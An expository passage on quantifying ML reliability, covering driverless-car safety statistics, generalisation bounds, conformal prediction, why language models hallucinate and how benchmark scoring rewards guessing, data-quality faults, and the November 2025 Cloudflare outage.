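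The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, treated each mile as a trial and a death as a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a driverless fleet does no worse therefore takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

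That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Once deaths occur, the precision of the estimate depends on how many there have been. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet needs (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. To show that a fleet with death rate λ is safer than human drivers with rate H, the distance is

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

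where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fleet is 20% safer, n is 11 billion miles. If it is 5% safer, n is 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before they put the cars on sale.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to RAND's 275 million, but it does not prove the same thing, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had already been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either.

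With only two fatal crashes, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo's fleet could be much safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley whom Zipper interviewed, divided miles by deaths and got a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles, but chance could easily explain the difference with so few events. The two rates also count deaths differently. A death in a crash between two cars counts once in the national figure, but if each car had its own record, the death would appear in both. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone, and Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison would need around 2 billion miles.

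Less severe crashes are more frequent, so the evidence on them is far stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The upper 95% limit on a count of 3 is 7.8, less than a seventh of 58, so chance cannot explain the gap. Crashes with any reported injury are 82% below the benchmark.

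Bias could still explain part of the reduction. Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with no passenger who could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. That analysis is Waymo's own, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate when it studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 68% below that of human drivers, for crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher.

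The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that in 48 of 78 serious crashes Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Police told CBS News that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (*Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). Waymo counts all crashes, including those somebody else caused, because leaving those out would be fair only if the human benchmark left them out too.

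The two assumptions behind the bounds are harder to satisfy. The 271.3 million miles include driving by many versions of the software, and a bound on their average error rate does not limit the error rate of the next version. Koopman proposes that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo tests every release separately before deployment, but splitting its mileage by version would leave fewer crashes per version and much wider intervals. The comparison also covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in.

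### Bounds from the training data

A test set costs money and uses up examples that could have improved the model. The training data can also give a bound, using the same kind of correction as for the fifty versions, because training also chooses among candidates. If training could have produced any of M rules, Hoeffding's margin becomes √(ln(M/d)/(2n)), and it holds for all of them at once, including the one that training picked.

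Even a small neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has M = 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 60,000 training images, the margin is 13.6, so the error rate is at most 1,360 percentage points above the training error. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The classical theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaces M with a finer measure, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For large networks, this number usually exceeds the number of training examples, which makes this bound vacuous too.

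In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that no refinement of this kind could help. They trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. On new photographs from ten categories, such a network can only guess, so it is wrong 90% of the time. Any bound that depends only on the type of network and its training error must hold for this network too, so it cannot go below 90% for the same network trained on correct labels, even if that network is nearly always right.

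A useful bound has to depend on the particular rule that training found. One way is to allow simple rules a larger share of the failure probability than complicated ones. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code for writing rules down. A rule that takes L bits receives a share 2^(−L) of d. These shares add up to at most 1, so with probability at least 1 − d every rule satisfies

R_P(f) ≤ ê + √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

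where ê is now the error rate on the training data. If someone can compress the trained network to 1,000 bytes, L is 8,000 and the margin for 60,000 images is 21.5 points. That is loose, but it rules something out. The network trained on random labels escapes the formula's reach because a description of it has to contain the labels it memorised, which makes L large.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Instead of one setting of the parameters, they concern a model that draws its parameters at random from a distribution ρ each time it makes a prediction. The developer fixes a reference distribution μ before training, and training produces ρ. Then, with probability at least 1 − d,

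average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(2√n/d)) / (2n))

KL(ρ‖μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from the reference. It stays small if many neighbouring settings work equally well, since ρ can then be wide. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this in 2017 on networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Their bound was about 16% for a network with an actual error of about 3%, and it was one of the first non-vacuous bounds on a modern network.

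### Bounds for language models

The formulas above are also hard to apply to text, because they require a loss with a fixed range and independent trials. The usual loss for text is the number of bits a model needs to encode the next token (a word or piece of a word), which has no upper limit, and the tokens in a document depend on one another.

Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which caps the loss, and treated whole documents as the trials. They also restricted training to a small set of adjustable directions so that the trained model compressed well. For a model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, they proved a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens gives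 a loss of 15.6 bits, and an ordinary model of that size has a loss of between four and five. The bound therefore shows that the model learned something that carries over to new documents, but it leaves most of the model's performance unexplained.

A second 2024 paper by Lotfi and colleagues used individual tokens as the trials, which gives far more of them. Its mathematics allows each token to depend on those before it, and its bounds cover models with up to 70 billion parameters. The claim is narrower, however, because the bounds apply only to how well a model would predict other possible next tokens after the passages in its training data, not after passages it has never seen.

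In 2025 Finzi and colleagues showed that such bounds tighten as models grow, when developers divide their computing budget efficiently between parameters and data, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters per token then stays constant, but the loss of larger models varies less from token to token, and rounding their parameters to fewer bits degrades them less. Both effects lower the bound on the gap between training loss and true loss.

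These results are much less useful to an operator than a test on new cases. Testing a thousand new cases bounds the error rate of the model as deployed, while the compression bounds apply to a compressed or specially trained version. They also bound the model's error in predicting text of the same kind as its training data, but a model can predict such text well and still answer questions wrongly. For false statements, the known theory gives a lower bound instead of an upper one. The training-data bounds do explain why networks large enough to memorise their data can still be accurate on new examples.

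### Conformal prediction

If the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, the operator knows that up to 3% of the answers may be wrong, but not how much to doubt a particular answer. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, the operator instead chooses an acceptable miss rate a, and the method expands each answer into a set of possible answers that omits the correct one with probability at most a.

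Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four causes of chest pain. The hospital takes n = 99 past patients whose diagnosis is known and whom the developer did not use for training. For each of them it calculates a calibration score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A score near 0 means that the model was confidently right, and a score near 1 that it considered the truth unlikely. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

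⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a = 0.1 this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the hospital takes the 90th smallest of its 99 scores. Say it is 0.85. For each new patient, the prediction set then contains every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Diagnosis | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 0.60 | 0.30 |
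| Heart attack | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Acid reflux | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Clot in the lung | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Prediction set | Strain, heart attack | All four |

To prove this, we rank the new patient's score together with the other 99. If the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the new score does not exceed the threshold, which means that its rank is 90 or lower. This happens with probability 90%. In general, the probability that the set contains the truth, called the coverage, is at least 1 − a and, without ties, at most 1 − a + 1/(n + 1).

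The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one but needs larger sets, and a set with all four diagnoses is little help to a doctor. There can also be too few calibration patients. With n = 8, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the only set that guarantees the coverage is the one with all four diagnoses.

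### Average coverage and group coverage

The 90% coverage is an average over new patients and over the possible choices of the 99 calibration patients. A hospital calibrates once and keeps its threshold, which may by bad luck be too low. A hospital's actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points with 99 calibration patients, and about 1 percentage point with 999. A hospital that wants to be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 90% can use the 95th smallest of the 99 scores as its threshold instead of the 90th, based on the same binomial calculation that bounds an error rate.

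A guarantee that averages over patients can hold even when coverage is much lower for some groups. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of the four-fifths of patients who are under 75 and for 70% of the rest, average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. Coverage can be even lower for rare diagnoses. If 2% of patients have a clot in the lung, a method whose sets never include a clot misses the diagnosis in all of them but lowers average coverage by at most two percentage points.

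Calibrating separately for each group remedies this. The threshold for older patients comes from older patients' scores, and the threshold for clots comes from the scores of patients who had a clot. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee if it contributes at least nine calibration patients. With so few patients, the threshold is the group's largest score, and the sets tend to be large.

Splitting patients into ever smaller groups cannot produce a guarantee for each individual patient. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage for every individual input without further assumptions must give sets too large to be useful. The exact same input almost never recurs, so the calibration data don't show how the model performs on it. The statement "this patient's diagnosis is in the set with 90% probability" therefore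 goes beyond what the method proves, unless "this patient" means a patient drawn at random from a stated group.

### Coverage when the data change

Exchangeability fails when new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients. Suppose that walk-in patients made up 90% of the calibration records and ambulance patients 10%, and that the sets cover 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, for an average of 90%. If a neighbouring emergency department then closes and ambulance patients rise to half of the total, coverage drops to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%, even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

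Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to recover the lost coverage by weighting the calibration scores. Each record's weight is the frequency of its kind of patient among current patients divided by the frequency in the calibration data. Here that is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for walk-in patients and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for ambulance patients. The hospital sorts the scores as before, but sets the threshold at the score where the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new patient's weight. This restores the 90% guarantee if the weights are right and patients with the same inputs have the same mix of diagnoses as before.

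Weighting reduces precision because the few ambulance records now carry half of the weight. In a calibration set of 89 walk-in and 10 ambulance patients, the weighted scores are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot help with kinds of patients missing from the records, since there are no scores to weight. In practice, the hospital also has to estimate the weights, and errors in them reduce coverage. Bounding the error rate in a new population involves the same problem, because it requires measuring how much that population differs from the old one.

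Where nobody knows how the data are changing, the threshold can follow the misses. In the adaptive method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the hospital replaces the fixed a with a value a_t that it updates after each patient:

a_(t+1) = a_t + g · (a − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the set missed the true diagnosis and 0 if it contained it, and g is a small step. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.01, each miss lowers a_t by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so a_t stays around the same level only if one set in ten misses. When a_t falls below zero, the set contains every diagnosis and cannot miss, so a_t rises again and cannot drift far below zero. If a_t starts at 0.1, the share of misses over T patients therefore differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + g)/(gT). This bound is 9.1 percentage points for T = 1,000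 and 0.9 for T = 10,000.

This calculation requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the patients. It does require the true diagnosis to be known soon after each prediction, which is realistic for tomorrow's electricity demand but often not for an illness. The guarantee also covers only the long-run error rate. A method that gave nine out of every ten patients the complete list of diagnoses and the tenth an empty set would satisfy it. After an abrupt change, the sets for the first patients miss the true diagnosis too often, and larger sets for later patients bring the average back to the target. A correct long-run error rate also does not show that the model withstands tampering with any particular input. Certified bounds for that case require a different kind of proof.

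## Why language models produce false statements

When a language model has no information about a question, it often gives a specific, confident and false answer. Researchers call this a hallucination, although it has little in common with human hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

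Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to some false answers even if every training text is true. They also argue that models still give false answers after later training because most tests reward guessing.

### Judging whether a statement is valid

The theorem links producing true statements to recognising them. A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts V and errors E. Training texts come from a distribution p that contains only valid texts. The trained model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

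In the recognition task, a coin flip decides whether a judge receives a valid text drawn from p or an error picked uniformly at random from E. The judge must say which it is. Any language model can serve as the judge if we accept x as valid when p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. Write err_iiv ("is it valid") for the share of texts that this judge gets wrong. Then

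err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, T is the set of texts the judge accepts, and δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)| is the difference between how often the model generates texts in T and how often they occur in the training distribution p.

To prove the bound, suppose first that the judge accepts an error. The model generates that text with probability above 1/|E|, but it appears in the recognition task with probability only 1/(2|E|). The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the recognition task.

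Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up a share r of the training distribution. This adds r/2 to err_iiv. The model must give all rejected texts together a probability of at least r − δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, falls on errors. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

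For example, the training sample may never mention the birthdays of n people. Ignoring leap years, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| = 1/364. Nothing in the sample favors any date, so the model gives every statement the same probability, 1/(365n). This is below the threshold of 1/(364n), so the judge rejects every text and is wrong about the valid half. With err_iiv = 1/2 and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

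### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often facts missing from a training set will come up, even though nobody can list those facts. The probability that the next example will be new is roughly the share of examples in the sample that occur exactly once.

Suppose the training data contain N = 10 million statements of birthdays, and 2 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate, sr, is then 20%. About 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will concern people missing from the data, and the model can only guess at their birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

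err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With δ = 0, the bound is 15.3% for 10 million statements and 18.9% for a billion, so "at least a fifth" is an approximation for large N. The bound is close to the best possible, because the paper also gives an algorithm that matches its training distribution and errs at a rate barely above sr.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. Obituary writers give dates because they know them, and a model that imitates their text gives dates just as often, even when it has not learned the correct ones.

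The bound fits the familiar observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the data. But models also invent books and articles, even though publications are usually mentioned several times. DeepSeek-V3 also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models rather than missing facts. A language model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out step by step and counts the Ds correctly.

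### Limits of the theorem

The bound is informative only when δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model generated texts in T less often than they occur in the training distribution, raising all their probabilities by a common factor would lower the training loss, so training is unfinished until the gap is nearly closed.

Later training can break this link. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem allows this because the program's output differs so much from its training text that δ is large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain.

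The birthday result also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and unrelated to the answers about other people. That is nearly true of birthdays, but a person's name is a clue to their nationality, so a model can guess nationalities much better than the singleton rate suggests. *Innovation* (2026) examines a related weakness in a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the birthday result builds. As the training corpus grows, the theorem's bound weakens until it gives no limit, unless no unseen statement is much more probable than the others. The paper also distinguishes whether a calibrated model must hallucinate from how often it does, and proves new lower bounds on the rate.

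*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a setting without calibration. An adversary picks a hidden language (an infinite set of strings) from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. After each, an algorithm must produce a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it errs if that string is outside the language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if the collection is countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm eventually stops erring, but its outputs may cover a vanishing share of the language.

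Panigrahi and colleagues show that for every rate β above 0 and up to 1, there is an uncountable collection of languages for which the lowest achievable long-run share of errors is exactly β. These theorems do not predict any chatbot's error rate, because an uncountable collection necessarily contains languages that no computer program can recognise, and because learning from examples chosen by an adversary is harder than learning from ordinary text.

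### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a guess that is right with probability q scores q points on average. Abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher average score however small q is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

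They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, which is a slip.) The expected score of an answer is then

q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

which is positive only when q is above 0.75. At 60% confidence an answer loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. Examiners have long used such penalties. The new suggestions are to tell the model the penalty and to use it in the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test that few people read.

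*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published successor to the 2025 paper, uses two OpenAI models to show how much the choice of score matters. Both models answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with no mention of any penalty. The last two columns apply penalties to those results, in points per 100 questions.

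| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that instruction came from abstaining.

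The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four larger models. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. Accuracy fell for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1, the method improved all four scores, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. The slight apparent improvement with no penalty came from a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

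### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Stating a penalty for wrong answers may not make models abstain more often. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions, with instructions to maximise the expected score. Abstention stayed near zero as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that the models' stated confidence also hardly changed as the penalty grew. The models still answered when they had expressed doubt, even when the expected score was well below zero.

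Models did abstain more at higher thresholds in experiments by Kalai and colleagues. Without the two-answer check, however, all four models still did worse at penalties of 3 and 9 than a program that always abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B also abstained more often as the instructed threshold rose. Without a threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%.

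The wording of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites experiments in which an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. A model can therefore abstain more because the prompt mentions abstention, without comparing its confidence with the threshold. This weakens the case for stated penalties as an immediate remedy, but not the argument about incentives, which concerns the models developers choose to train and release.

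### Training models to abstain

Training experiments give more direct evidence that the reward matters. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If "I don't know" and a false answer both score −1, the algorithm favors neither over the other. *TruthRL* (2025) scores "I don't know" as 0 instead, so the algorithm favors it over the false answer. Abstention quickly fell to almost nothing during training when it scored the same as a false answer, but persisted when it scored 0. *TIAR* (2026) puts the resulting reduction in hallucination at 19.1%.

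Training can also make a model abstain too often. On hard questions early in training, most groups contain only false answers and abstentions, so the algorithm keeps reinforcing abstention. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) describes this collapse, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses it as a caveat to penalising errors.

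Alternatively, developers can have the model always answer and state its confidence, then reward correctness and deduct a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. Correctness must carry the greater weight, because otherwise training can favour deliberately false answers. For example, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 2 on the Brier penalty, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected score of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, while a deliberately false answer at 0% confidence scores 0.

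*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a correct incentive also does not give the model an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model that is 90% confident of a false date will state it even at a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

Letting a model search supplies some of the facts it lacks, and several studies have found that this reduces hallucination. But searches sometimes find nothing useful, and in those cases grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore trains search agents with a reward for abstaining that is larger when their estimated chance of success is lower.

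### Measured rates in late 2026

The leading models are wrong much less often than a year ago. In November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across professional fields, the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page later listed Claude Fable 5.1 with a net score of 43 on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first at 67. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Claude Mythos Preview's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal Anthropic test that the model took without search.

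| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| 100Q-Hard, Claude Mythos Preview | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The two Fable models left the same share of questions unanswered, so the drop in wrong answers came with more correct answers, not more abstention. The figures do not isolate the effect of new scoring rules, because developers change the data, size and training of their models at the same time.

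Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all answers that were not correct. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, although it is wrong on only 12% of all questions. Versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, at 1%. A model that knows little can achieve a low rate by refusing most questions, so the rate is not very informative without the model's accuracy.

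Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when answering factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank it above Mythos 5.

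## Invalid data in training and use

A model computes an output for any number it receives, whether or not the number means what it should. Suppose a clinic estimates the risk of a complication from a patient's blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). It calculates

z = 0.03 × glucose − 4.2

and converts z into a probability with the same formula as the hospital's deterioration score.

A reading of 180 mg/dL gives z = 1.2 and a risk of 77%. A laboratory that reports in millimoles per litre would record the same blood sugar level as 10, and the formula would then give z = −3.9 and a risk of 2%. A true reading of 10 mg/dL would mean the patient was close to death from low blood sugar, but the formula does not check whether a reading is plausible, and nothing in the 2% result shows that the input was wrong.

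### Confidence far from the training data

In this formula, strange inputs make the model more confident, when it would be more useful if they made it less so. If a nurse types 1,800 instead of 180, z is 49.8 and the predicted risk is indistinguishable from 100%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of neural networks makes high-confidence predictions on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite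 in number. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit and its probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region.

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by a constant is a common remedy for overconfidence, but an input then only has to be scaled up by a larger factor to produce the same confidence. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on photographs in ten categories. Training the second network to be unsure about noise raised its median factor to 45 but did not remove the effect.

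The theorem does not directly apply to valid images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but a glucose field has no limits unless somebody sets them. Other kinds of model extrapolate differently. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, gives 1,800 the same answer as every other value above its highest threshold, but it does not reject the value either.

### Missing values, duplicates and wrong labels

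The software has to replace a blank glucose field with a value before the formula can use it. If it fills in 0, the calculated risk is 1.5%. If it follows an old convention and writes 999 for "not measured", the calculated risk is almost 100%. Many programs use NaN ("not a number"), a special value that turns any sum containing it into NaN. Computers treat "NaN is greater than 0.5" as false, so a rule that raises an alarm above 0.5 doesn't raise one.

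Replacing a missing value with the training data average is safer, but it hides the fact that the value was missing, which can be informative. For example, doctors often skip tests on patients who look well. Developers therefore sometimes add an input that records whether a value is missing, and the model learns to associate missing results with better health. If the laboratory analyser breaks down, the sickest patients will have missing results too, and the model will tend to underestimate their risk.

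Duplicated records get too much weight in training. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples merges its 10,000 admissions with a table of laboratory reports, and each of the 500 patients who deteriorated then appears three times. The share of deteriorating patients rises from 5% to 1,500/11,000, or 13.6%, and a model trained on these records will overstate the risk for ordinary patients. If copies of the same record are in both the training and the test data, the model can also score well on the test by memorizing them.

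With wrong training labels, the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. Let q be the true risk for a certain kind of patient, and suppose clerks flip a random share ν of all labels. The share of these patients with a positive label is then

q(1 − ν) + (1 − q)ν = ν + (1 − 2ν)q

If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped (ν = 10%), a true risk of 90% looks like 82%. The probabilities move towards 50% but do not cross it, so an ideal learner with enough data would still raise the same alarms at a 50% cut-off. Large networks, however, can memorise the wrong labels. If clerks instead fail to record 40% of deteriorations and make no other mistakes, the apparent risk is 0.6 times the true risk, so a patient with a true risk of 80% gets 48% and no alarm. The test records usually come from the same clerks, so the test does not reveal the problem. Attackers who choose which labels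 to change can do more damage with fewer changes.

### Differences between training and live pipelines

Before data reach a model, other code converts units, fills in missing values and turns categories into numbers. Developers often write this code twice, once for training and once for live use, and the two versions can differ.

*Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance script with a column for whether a vehicle has previous damage. The script numbers the answers in the training data and then numbers those in the validation data separately, so "Yes" becomes 1 in the first set and 0 in the second. Nothing crashes, but the model treats damaged vehicles as undamaged. The function that assigns the numbers, scikit-learn's LabelEncoder, sorts the answers first, so the numbers change only when the second file lacks some of the answers, not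 because of the order in which they appear, as Meijer and colleagues claim. The fault is hard to track down because a batch in which everybody answered "Yes" would trigger it, but a mixed batch would not.

Their tool, which reads scripts without running them, flagged 472 such mismatches in a sample of 7,235 public scripts. Some of these will be false alarms. Both reviewers reached a verdict on eight structural faults, and two of those turned out to be false alarms.

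A direct test is to run the same records through both pipelines and compare the results. *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and Spinellis, 2026) found an example of a developer doing this in a collection of 1.09 million statements that people had written to check their work. Most checks are much weaker. Of 816 statements that the researchers classified by hand, 85% only displayed something for the developer to look at, and 15% were assertions, which stop the program if a condition fails. In the full collection, about 8% were assertions.

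Mismatches can also come from outside the team. A table's schema specifies its columns and their types. If another department reorders the columns, a model that reads them by position may treat a heart rate as a glucose level. At Cloudflare, a change in the schema information that a database returned led to a global outage.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network stands between many websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program, and customers can block requests based on the score. A file lists the model's inputs, called features. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in the network so that the model can keep up with new bots.

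Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see descriptions of some underlying tables they could already read. The query for the feature file specified the table's name but not its database, so after the change it returned matching columns from a second database as well as the original one. Each row still described a real feature, but many features appeared more than once.

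The proxy, the software that handles each request, reserves memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. The account describes the file as doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so part of the increase remains unexplained. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two reacted differently to the file.

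| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the file | Crashed on an error that the code did not handle | Kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero |
| What visitors saw | Error pages | Normal pages, unless the site blocked bots |
| Who was affected | Customers whose traffic passed through the bot module | Customers who used the score in their rules |

The crash did more harm, because it took down services that did not need a bot score. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. But the old proxy's zero scores were harder to notice than error pages, because zero is a legitimate score. Sites on that proxy that blocked likely bots turned away large numbers of human visitors, and nothing in the responses showed that the scores were meaningless.

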